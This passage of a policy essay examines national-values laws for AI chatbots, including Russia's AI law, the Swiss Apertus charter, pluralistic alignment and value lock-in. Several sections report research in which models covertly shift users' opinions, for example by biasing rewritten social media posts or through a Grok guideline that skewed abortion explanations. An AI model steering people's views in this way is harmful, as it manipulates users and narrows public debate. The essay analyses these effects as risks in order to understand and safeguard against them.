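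The ministry adopted some of the proposals. The government dropped the ban on foreign models and, according to CNews, decided by June not to require Russian models in all the country's information systems. The technology site ServerNews (2026) explained that the government also dropped the category of "trusted" models for critical infrastructure because FSTEC and the FSB already set requirements for software there. In www1.ru's *AI Law “Lost its Teeth”* (2026), deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the aim was to create conditions in which Russian AI would "receive priority support".

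The main provisions came into force in September 2026, without the delay the banks wanted. In April, people were still discussing September 2027 as a possible starting date. Companies that already use a large model have a transition period until 2032, which gives them most of the time they wanted, but developers who want one of the new statuses have to prepare much sooner.

The government kept the wording on values but changed the consequences of not conforming. A model that does not conform can still enter the market, so the example the European businesses used no longer applies. But the phrase "the strong family" will still help determine who receives state support, which is also a legally significant decision.

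In July Business FM reported complaints that the revised bill left key terms unexplained, failed to protect citizens' rights and could entrench the largest companies, although others in the industry preferred it to the first version. The Duma adopted the bill 13 days after receiving it. After the vote, Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the security company InfoWatch, said legislators had ignored experts' opinions and acted with unprecedented speed.

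Much of the detail was still missing in October, when the ministry said it was preparing six sets of rules under the law, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). After the ministry published drafts in November, an expert told Business FM that the bureaucratic obstacles could slow the development of Russian models. Large companies such as Sberbank and Yandex can manage the expense of the extra paperwork. A small developer may decide that approval is not worth the cost of an examination whose standard it cannot predict, and sell an unapproved model to private customers instead.

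## Can a national-values duty be reconciled with pluralistic alignment?

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people with differing values, whereas a national-values duty gives developers one official set. The two can coexist if the law only prohibits specified content, but not if it requires AI to promote the official position whenever it answers a question that divides the country.

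### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a language model to be pluralistic. One is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

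A steerable model can answer faithfully from a requested perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of that population holds an opinion, the model expresses it about 30% of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of these approaches. A model that presents a range of views can give a weak one more credit than it deserves. Steering a model to reflect a group's views can reduce that group to a stereotype. A model that matches the opinions of a population repeats harmful ones in proportion to their popularity, and someone has to decide which population it should match.

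Later research has mostly dealt with how to build and measure such models. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, combined a general model with smaller ones that each represented a community, and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give several perspectives by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists steering methods that adapt a model to a user or group using very little information.

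*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes two measures for the Overton form. Let H be the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, and M the set that the model presents:

- coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|, the share of people's views that the model mentions
- validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|, the share of the model's views that people actually support

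A model can increase its coverage by listing more views, but its validity falls if it invents some of them.

### A country split 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of a country's adults think an unhappy couple with young children should stay together, and 40% think they should separate. The official list of national values includes "the strong family", which the authorities interpret as favouring the majority's view. A user asks a chatbot what such a couple should do.

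An Overton-pluralistic model would explain both views, since 40% is a significant part of the population. Its coverage and validity would both be 100%, while a model that gave only the official view would have a coverage of 50%. But these scores depend on who decides what belongs in H. If the authorities include only their own view, the one-sided answer scores 100% on both measures and the balanced answer has a validity of 50%. Sorensen and colleagues allow top-down restrictions, such as safety rules, on what counts as reasonable. A government could present its official view as one of these, so the definition alone does not ensure that the model includes the view of the 40%.

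The user could tell a steerable model that she agrees with the minority and wants to know how to separate with the least harm to the children. A law would let the model help her if it governed only the default answer, but might not if it governed every answer. Examiners may also find it hard to tell whether a model has really adopted the requested perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one of the domains it examined, models had similar output accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision process followed the organisation's policy.

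A distributionally pluralistic model, asked the same question in 100 separate conversations, would advise the couple to stay together about 60 times and to separate about 40 times. This is useful to a researcher trying out a survey, but it is a poor way to advise a couple, because the advice depends on chance. If a test of national values uses "stay together" as the reference answer, a model that represents the nation perfectly scores 60%. It would fail a test made up of such questions with a pass mark of 90%, while a model that always gave the majority answer, ignoring two-fifths of the population, would get full marks.

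The table shows what different duties would allow in this example.

| What the law requires | Can the model give both views? | Can it argue for separating if asked? | Can it match the 60–40 split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid specified content, such as incitement to violence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mention the official view in every answer | Yes | Yes, with the official view added | Yes, if it may still recommend separating |
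| Give the official view unless the user asks for another | Not by default | Yes | No |
| Promote the official view in every answer | No | No | No |

China's testing standard comes closest to the duty to avoid specified content, and the American order on federal purchases allows steering. Russia's law could fit any row of the table until the government defines "conform."

### Does a nation have values of its own?

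A national list would leave out fewer people if most disagreement about values were between countries. Suppose one country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question and an equally large neighbour splits 40 to 60. The majorities disagree, but the difference between the countries accounts for only 4% of the total variation in people's answers. The other 96% is disagreement within each country. If the countries split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90, the difference accounts for 64%.

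*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a 2019 survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon, 39% in Palestine and 25% in Jordan had used personal connections to get public services. Although the Lebanese figure is more than twice the Jordanian one, differences between the three populations account for only about 6% of the variation among individuals if each population is weighted equally. The survey measured behaviour in neighbouring societies, so it is only a rough guide to values elsewhere.

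Attitudes to homosexuality depend more on the country. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which majorities, often very large, reject it across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. A government may therefore be roughly right about what "the nation" thinks on one question and badly wrong on the next. It would need evidence for each question, which a list of values such as "the strong family" doesn't provide.

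### Can models represent a nation's views?

Developers have trouble making a model reflect even good surveys. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence, from their own experiments and earlier work, that standard alignment methods may make models less representative of the spread of opinion in a population. They also cite studies in which many models leaned towards the views of people who were male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. They recommend comparing whole distributions of answers, because averages can mislead. In the 60–40 country, a model that always says "stay together" gives the most common answer but never gives the minority's answer.

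Building a model at home does not solve this. Apertus is an open model developed by Swiss public institutions, including the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), its technical report, shows that the larger Apertus model, before fine-tuning, scored 60.2% on a test of knowledge about Switzerland, compared with 68.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and 72.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The test covers facts, and a model could know Swiss geography well but misjudge Swiss opinion. Still, a model that knows less about a country than foreign models do is unlikely to represent that country's people better just because it was built there.

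### The case for national values

Every chatbot has to respond to contested questions, and if no public body influences the answers, companies decide alone. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) argues that whoever trains a model decides its values and what it refuses. Schlag has an interest in this argument as a co-leader of the Apertus project, but it is hard to dispute. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), which uses Denmark as its example, adds that leading companies design their models to work everywhere, which in practice makes them "fully accountable nowhere". Danish voters who dislike their government's AI policy can help vote it out, but they have no vote in an American company.

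This democratic argument is strongest for values that elected representatives adopt after an open debate, and so weaker for the Russian and Chinese lists.

People in a small country may also have cultural reasons not to want all their advice to come from models that take American family life for granted. Kazeev and Phan, who mostly oppose aligning models with local attitudes, agree that advice is incompetent if it ignores how much people in a culture rely on their families in old age. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that one universal framework cannot serve every use of AI. They place national values below universal ethics and above the rules of particular organisations, with each layer constraining those below it.

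These are better arguments for building local models than for restricting what all models may say. A government can pay for a chatbot that speaks Romansh and understands local customs, and let people choose whether to use it. A defender of a duty could reply that few people will choose a local model if foreign ones work better. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that weaknesses on key tasks still limit Apertus's ability to compete. But those weaknesses are a reason to improve the model, which a values duty on its competitors would not do.

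### Minorities, dissenters and users abroad

The 40% who disagree with the majority are also part of the nation. If the law requires the majority's answer, they pay taxes for the regulator, and perhaps for the model, but receive advice that treats their view as a failing. They may also miss out on practical help. A woman in an unhappy marriage might need to know how separation would affect her home and children, and a model that keeps praising strong families may tell her too little about this. The European Court of Human Rights has refused to make a minority's rights depend on the majority's approval, but that principle protects her only if a court can apply it to the model.

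Dissenters may not belong to any recognised group. A member of a conservative church who privately favours divorce is poorly served by a model that represents the nation or by one that assumes she shares her church's views. Steering works better for her because she can describe her own position, provided the law lets the model follow her instructions.

A national-values duty is also hard to apply to users with ties to several countries. Suppose a Turkish citizen in Berlin asks in Russian whether to leave her husband. A model could infer German values from her location, Turkish values from her citizenship or Russian values from her language. Kazeev and Phan recommend asking the user when missing context matters. Asking would settle which country's divorce law she needs, but she may not want any government's view of marriage.

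Models are also used outside the countries that build them. In an article that Liip republished, Ibrahim reports that Apertus has passed four million downloads and that AI Singapore chose it as the basis for a version of its SEA-LION models. People in Singapore may therefore use a model whose principles the Swiss wrote, though its openness makes those principles easier to find and change.

### Aspirations or existing attitudes?

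Kazeev and Phan object to having a model copy any population's attitudes, whether national or global. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. A model that faithfully represented those adults' views would sometimes recommend hitting a child. People also tend to reward answers that agree with them, even though they say they want accurate ones.

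Their alternative is to train models towards what people aspire to. A model should solve the user's problem competently, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they call a floor. Above it, models should adapt to local conventions and present the range of reasonable views on genuine value conflicts. The question about the unhappy couple would probably fall above the floor, so the model would explain both views but have to be accurate about how separation affects children.

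A law can conflict with the floor by controlling what a model says. If it requires the model to leave something out, Kazeev and Phan recommend interpreting the requirement narrowly and telling users about the omission where possible. If it requires a false statement, the model can sometimes refuse to discuss the subject. If the law also forbids that refusal, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

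This approach has a weakness, because governments also describe their lists as aspirations. Decree 809 lists mercy as a traditional value, though nobody thinks that all Russians are merciful. Kazeev and Phan answer that their floor has external benchmarks. They argue that a factual claim can be checked against reality and advice against its results, but a view about gender roles can't be checked in this way. They concede that their choice of benchmarks comes from a particular tradition. Their distinction gives a good reason to forbid compulsory falsehoods, but it helps less with a phrase like "the strong family", where someone still has to decide what people aspire to. German judges had the same freedom to decide when they considered only the opinions of "fair and just thinkers".

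### The Swiss AI Charter

The developers of Apertus tried to base a model on national values, though no law required them to. Their Swiss AI Charter, whose first version dates from August 2025, draws on constitutional principles such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. It has 11 articles and is a little over two pages long.

Most of the charter concerns how a model should answer. The model should separate facts from opinions, admit uncertainty and explain any compromise between values. It should accept that there are several legitimate world-views, avoid taking sides too soon, and distinguish defending fundamental rights from supporting a party. A model that followed these clauses would give the unhappy couple both views, because no article requires it to promote marriage.

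The charter is only partly neutral. Article 7 favors consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Someone who wants rapid reform directed from the capital might find the model unhelpful.

To find out whether the public agreed, Hernández-Cano and colleagues recruited 163 Swiss residents through a laboratory at ETH Zurich and Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They based the results on the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Participants read the full text of each article, in random order, and rated how far chatbots should follow it on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". The table shows six of the results, with agreement rates that exclude people who were neutral or unsure.

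| Article | "Always/definitely yes" | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| Human agency | 70.2% | 96.7% |
| Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 94.9% |
| Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5% | 93.6% |
| Professional competence boundaries | 61.8% | 92.6% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report an average agreement rate of 97.3%, although the 11 rates they list average 96.4%. About 91% of all responses, including neutral ones, were favourable. The researchers conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

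The survey supports the more modest conclusion that few participants objected to these principles. The sample was small, and people in most countries would probably agree that a chatbot should prevent harm and use verified facts. Participants ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as the most important and placed collective decision-making, which contains some of the most typically Swiss ideas, among the lowest. They also did not have to judge answers to a divisive question. Both sides of the 60–40 split could approve of "respectful communication" and still disagree about what the model should tell the couple.

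Participants rated a finished text and could not propose alternatives. In an earlier experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public voted on rules suggested by other participants and could add their own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the model trained on the public's rules performed as well as the original or better. The Swiss developers plan to open their charter to wider participation.

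### How the charter entered training

The developers used the charter to train Apertus on controversial topics. An evaluator model received the charter, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. It then compared the five highest-rated answers in pairs. For other topics, an existing program scored answers for general quality.

The training method turned these rankings into rewards. For each question, the developers generated ten reference answers with Apertus. An answer that did at least as well as eight of the ten earned a reward of 0.8, and training made highly rewarded answers more likely. The recommended system prompt for chatbots also includes a summary of the charter, so the principles can influence answers through both the model's weights and its instructions.

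The evaluator that interpreted the Swiss principles was a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It was instructed to answer with only a number, without thinking or explaining, so a developer who disagreed with a rating had no explanation to examine. To check the evaluator, the team had a model make good answers progressively worse and tested whether the ratings fell. This shows whether the evaluator detects declining quality, but not whether Swiss residents would agree with its ratings on divorce or immigration. Schlag said in May 2026 that a variety of open-weight models judged the answers, which would at least reduce any one company's influence.

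The problem is wider than Apertus. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied on preferences instead. They warn that replacing human judges with AI models could close off other ways for people to contest a model's values. For Apertus, Swiss residents gave their opinion on the principles, but a model determined what those principles meant in practice.

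Good principles also do not guarantee good behaviour. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. The Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS, announced version 1.5 on 24 July (CSCS, 2026). According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the new version adheres more closely to the charter, now called the Apertus Charter. Most of the charter could apply in any country, so the new name suits it.

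### Writing disagreement into the text

Beltoft and colleagues propose a national charter that would record the view of the 40%. A committee of developers and citizens would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision leaves a matter open, such as a conflict between two countries' laws, until someone knows where and how the model will operate.

A contested provision contains the majority view and one or more minority views, with equal standing. A disagreement qualifies only if it continues after informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The question about the unhappy couple would probably qualify. A model could then present all the views, default to the majority view while making the minority views available, or refer the matter to a person. Beltoft and colleagues compare a minority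 view to a constitutional court's dissenting opinion, which later judges sometimes adopt.

A computer simulation tested the process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. A run succeeded if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded when up to 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, the process withstood almost any number of hostile citizens, but ordinary people had much less power.

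The simulation assumes that all the developers are honest and that every provision is objectively either harmful or harmless. A real 60–40 dispute has no such objective label, and each side may regard the other as the threat. The trusted seats protect the charter only if trustworthy people hold them. If a government filled them with its own supporters, it could use the same arrangement to outvote the citizens on every provision, and even on whether to record dissent.

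## Could national-values laws lock values in?

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes very hard to revise. No national-values law has caused it so far, and the laws are too new for anyone to expect that. But they give officials influence over what large numbers of people hear about contested questions. This creates a risk that the official values will become fixed, or that whoever has the authority to interpret them will rewrite them quickly and without much notice. If a national charter records a minority's view, a later majority can adopt that view more easily.

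### What "lock-in" means

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may later set and become "much harder to change" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022). According to *what is lock in*, a comparison of definitions on the forum LessWrong, he uses "lock-in" to mean that one ideology or value system takes control of part or all of the world and persists for an extremely long time.

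*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines global value lock-in as a drop in uncertainty about which values powerful actors will hold. Before lock-in, these actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. MacAskill prefers this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) because it covers rulers who could change their values but never will.

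MacAskill's main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. A dominant power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and stores copies of its original weights in several places. The power reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A single country could use the same method within its own borders.

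Today's laws are far from locking values in. No AI enforces Russia's Decree 809, and a president can replace it with another decree. The nearest equivalent to lock-in is the evaluator model. If an institute kept the same evaluator and reference answers for twenty years, it would judge the models of 2046 by the official interpretation of national values in 2026.

Rapid rewriting is almost the reverse. Suppose officials change the reference answer on divorce in May and change it back in November. The values are not locked in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, because nobody knows what they will be next year. But the officials keep their authority to decide them. German law after 1933 shows that an open standard can very quickly come to support opposite values while its wording stays the same.

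### How models influence opinion

Chatbot answers can lock values in only if they change people's views, and there is good evidence that they can do this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites several experiments. People who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their own views on policy. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it could personalise its arguments. Short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This reduction was presumably good for the people concerned, so persuasion alone is not a sign of lock-in.

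Models can also alter what people tell one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to turn human-written texts on 13 contested topics into social media posts without changing their meaning. The models still shifted the texts in a consistent direction on most topics, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

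The researchers then simulated opinion in a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, some of whom let a model edit their posts. Each simulated user kept part of their original opinion and took the rest from the people they followed. In the simulations on abortion, the average opinion eventually moved up to 8.9 times as far as the editing alone would have moved it, because users passed the change on to others.

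A simpler version of their model shows what limits this effect. Let s be the weight people give their original opinion, and p the fraction of the way that the AI model pulls each text towards its own position. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the final shift in average opinion is (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)p) times the initial shift. With s at 30% and p at 10%, the final shift is about 1.9 times the initial shift. Lowering s to 10% raises this to about 4.7 times.

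Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that one line of instructions can affect every conversation. On X, readers can ask Grok to explain a post. The researchers ran this feature's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers traced the difference to a guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

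No law required that guideline. But a ministry that can tell developers what "the strong family" means could have a similar line added or removed within a day. A court's new reading of "good morals" spreads more slowly, through later judgments and lawyers' advice. Models also have consistent preferences among values, according to research reviewed in *Growth First, Care Second* (2026), whereas people who ask several friends about a moral dilemma will hear several opinions.

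### What a fixed answer could do

In the earlier example, a country is split 60 to 40 in favour of an unhappy couple with young children staying together. Suppose the law fixes "stay together" as the model's answer, and each round of conversations persuades 5% of those who still disagree. The share who disagree falls to 38% after one round and to 40% × 0.95ⁿ after n rounds. After 14 rounds it is about 19.5%, so about half the gap between public opinion and the model's position has closed.

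Now suppose the developer surveys the public before each round and has the model give each answer as often as people do. In the first round, it recommends staying together in 60% of conversations and separating in 40%. It persuades 1.2% of the population to favor staying together (5% × 40% × 60%) and 1.2% to favor separating (5% × 60% × 40%). These shifts cancel out, so opinion stays at 60%.

The table shows the share of adults who favour staying together under these and two other arrangements.

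| The model's answer | After 5 rounds | After 14 rounds | After 45 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "stay together" | 69% | 80.5% | 96% |
| Starts as "stay together", then moves a fifth of the way towards public opinion each round | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| Matches the latest survey | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gives everyone the majority answer from the latest survey | 69% | 80.5% | 96% |

The last row shows that frequent updates are not enough. Even if a developer surveyed the public every week, a model that gave everyone the majority's answer would shrink the minority as fast as a model whose answer never changed.

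The 5% is invented, and a round could last a week or ten years. Some people would ignore official advice or turn against it. Others would change their minds because of what happened in their own families. If such experiences pulled opinion back towards 60% as strongly as the model pulled it towards 100%, opinion would settle at 80%. The illustration also assumes that each round is as persuasive as the last, and experiments with only a few conversations cannot show that this is true.

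Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, analyse a more general model in which people adapt their values to changing circumstances, but with a lag even without AI. A personal assistant that pulls people towards its picture of their past values multiplies this lag by 1 + a/u, where a is the strength of the pull and u is how fast the assistant updates its picture. The lag doubles if a and u are equal, and is 11 times as long if u is a tenth of a.

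The extension to centrally chosen values is closer to a national-values duty. In it, two groups hold opposite values and never talk to each other, but they use assistants that follow the same fixed principles, midway between the two groups' values. If those principles influence each group as strongly as its own circumstances do, the distance between the groups halves. The principles can therefore reduce the variety of values in the country without favouring either side.

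### The lock-in hypothesis

A model that keeps learning from the public avoids pulling people toward a fixed answer, but it can make them more certain of what they already believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a model learns people's beliefs and repeats them back. People take this as independent confirmation and become more certain. The model then learns their greater certainty and passes it on, so people count the same evidence repeatedly.

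They model a group of one AI and N − 1 people who all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps receiving new measurements, which are noisy but correct on average. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's stated belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means full trust. They prove that the group eventually finds the true value if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but becomes confident in a false value if it is greater than 1.

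With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. A country of millions might not cross it because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The proof also assumes that there is a true value, which is doubtful for a question such as whether a couple should separate. On such a question, the danger is that opinion stays at 60% while both sides become so certain that new evidence about the children no longer affects them.

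Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who consulted an authority, using the same small OpenAI model for the people and the authority. The people started with real opinions from a Reddit forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's views and broadcast a summary, and the people then revised their views. On all four topics, their views converged near one extreme. Copies of one model may agree more readily than real people do, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

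For evidence from real users, they analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

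The researchers call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. People may also write to a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing their convictions. None of the models was under a national-values duty, so the study supports at most part of the mechanism.

### When official text becomes training data

Governments already influence models they do not regulate, through the text developers train them on. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared a large open collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share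 reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of the material.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, an American model with little Chinese in its training data, additional training on 6,400 scripted articles. Almost 80% of the time, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese texts had a weaker effect. Across 37 countries, commercial models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, but the Llama experiment shows that training on scripted articles can change a model's answers.

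The effect may be greater in languages with little text online. State media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European model, describes a related problem in Russian. Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, which leaves the official view over-represented on the web, so the model's developers filter Russian-language text.

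A national-values duty could add chatbot answers to this supply. Users copy the answers into posts and articles, developers collect them, and the next model learns the official view as if the public had arrived at it independently. An official who looked online for public opinion would then find apparent support for the required answer. Waight and colleagues measured state media, not chatbot text, so the size of this effect is not yet known.

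### Why values might keep changing

Morality clauses have been reinterpreted over time. French judges once annulled gifts to lovers but later came to uphold them, although the words "good morals" stayed the same. This is a good reason to doubt that open wording locks values in. But the French change depended on people who brought cases and appealed, and users have no such role in a conformity test. Open wording also carries a different risk, because it makes values easier to rewrite quickly.

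The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection to MacAskill in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias). Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change. Software often changes too, even though it could in principle last forever. Hanson thinks the greater risk comes from central powers strong enough to limit competition between values, including powers that people create to prevent lock-in. A regulator that decides which answers reflect national values is a modest example of such a power.

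Developers also retrain their models often, which might soon remove outdated opinions that a model picked up from old data. Retraining is less likely to remove outdated answers that a test requires, because every new model has to pass the same test until officials update it. Retraining can also continue the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe if it uses text that earlier models influenced.

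Users can consult other sources and discount a chatbot they distrust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model that tried to correct people's misconceptions was less persuasive when researchers had told participants it was biased against their party. The warning had a strong effect on four topics and almost none on two others. People can evidently resist a model's influence if they know about its bias, although in this experiment resisting made them more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

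Someone who asks a chatbot about divorce usually won't know that a reference answer influenced the reply. Other sources are also easier to find in some countries than in others. Russians may still use foreign models for most purposes, while China blocks many of them. People who avoid chatbots may still be affected because their friends use them. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' simulations, the network's average opinion shifted even though 40% of users never let a model edit their posts.

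One reply is that different national rules could preserve diversity worldwide. Suppose two countries of equal size split 60 to 40 and 40 to 60 on a question, and each government promotes its own majority's view until the splits are 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. The combined population is still divided 50 to 50, but the minority in each country has shrunk from 40% to 10%.

Countries locking in different values is still better than one set of values everywhere, because each country remains an example to the others. Reformers can point to a neighbour where couples separate without disaster. But people need to be able to read about the neighbour, and a law that controls what chatbots say about other countries could prevent that. MacAskill also points out that lock-in within one country could last indefinitely if the country came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of global power.

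### Safeguards

An expiry date would help prevent values from being frozen, because reference answers would lapse unless officials justified them again, so none could stay in place through neglect. In the illustration, a fixed answer that expired after five rounds would move opinion from 60% to 69%, rather than to 96%. But a legislature can renew a rule without much debate, and by then some voters will have heard the official answer many times. Officials could also still rewrite an answer before it expired.

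Publication is more useful against a government that rewrites what its values mean. xAI had published the instructions for the Grok feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could remove the guidelines one at a time and trace Grok's bias to one of them. A government could similarly publish every version of its reference answers, with the date of each change and the reason for it. Critics could then see when "the strong family" acquired a new meaning, though they would still need the freedom to object.

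Independent reviewers could look for effects that officials don't want to find. EU law already requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data on systemic risks. But Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a model that nudges people's opinions in one direction may not legally count as such a risk. Reviewers of a national-values test would therefore need an explicit mandate to examine bias, access to the model before and after each change, and protection from dismissal by the ministry whose answers they review.

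New surveys of public attitudes would show whether the official reading still has support. They should report the whole split, not only the majority, for the reason shown in the last row of the table. They should also compare people who often use chatbots with those who rarely do, since a poll of heavy users may partly measure the model's own influence. The two groups will also differ in other ways, such as age, so an experiment that randomly varied the chatbot's answers would be more reliable. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are well placed to run such experiments. Neither surveys nor experiments work well in a country that punishes dissent, because people there have reason to hide their views.

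Tomašev and colleagues propose a technical safeguard: weakening an assistant's influence on users whenever their values fall behind their circumstances. In their simulations, this frees users from outdated values after a sudden change. They concede that a real system would need a proxy for how far people's values lag. Whoever chose that proxy would decide which values suit the times, and so would hold much of the interpretive authority.

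They also acknowledge that their model assumes people should adapt to every change in circumstances. Attachment to older values can protect people, for example when a government is dismantling human rights. A system that updates quickly is less likely to lock values in, but it also makes them easier for a new government to replace.

Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as saying he would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether than lock in good values. For a national-values duty, this would mean setting no reference answer on questions that divide the public. He also describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to fix some institutions in place to keep values open. A legislature that insists on reference answers could apply this idea by making the procedure harder to change than the answers. It might require a two-thirds majority to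 abolish the review panel or the duty to publish, but only a simple majority to change what a chatbot must say about divorce.
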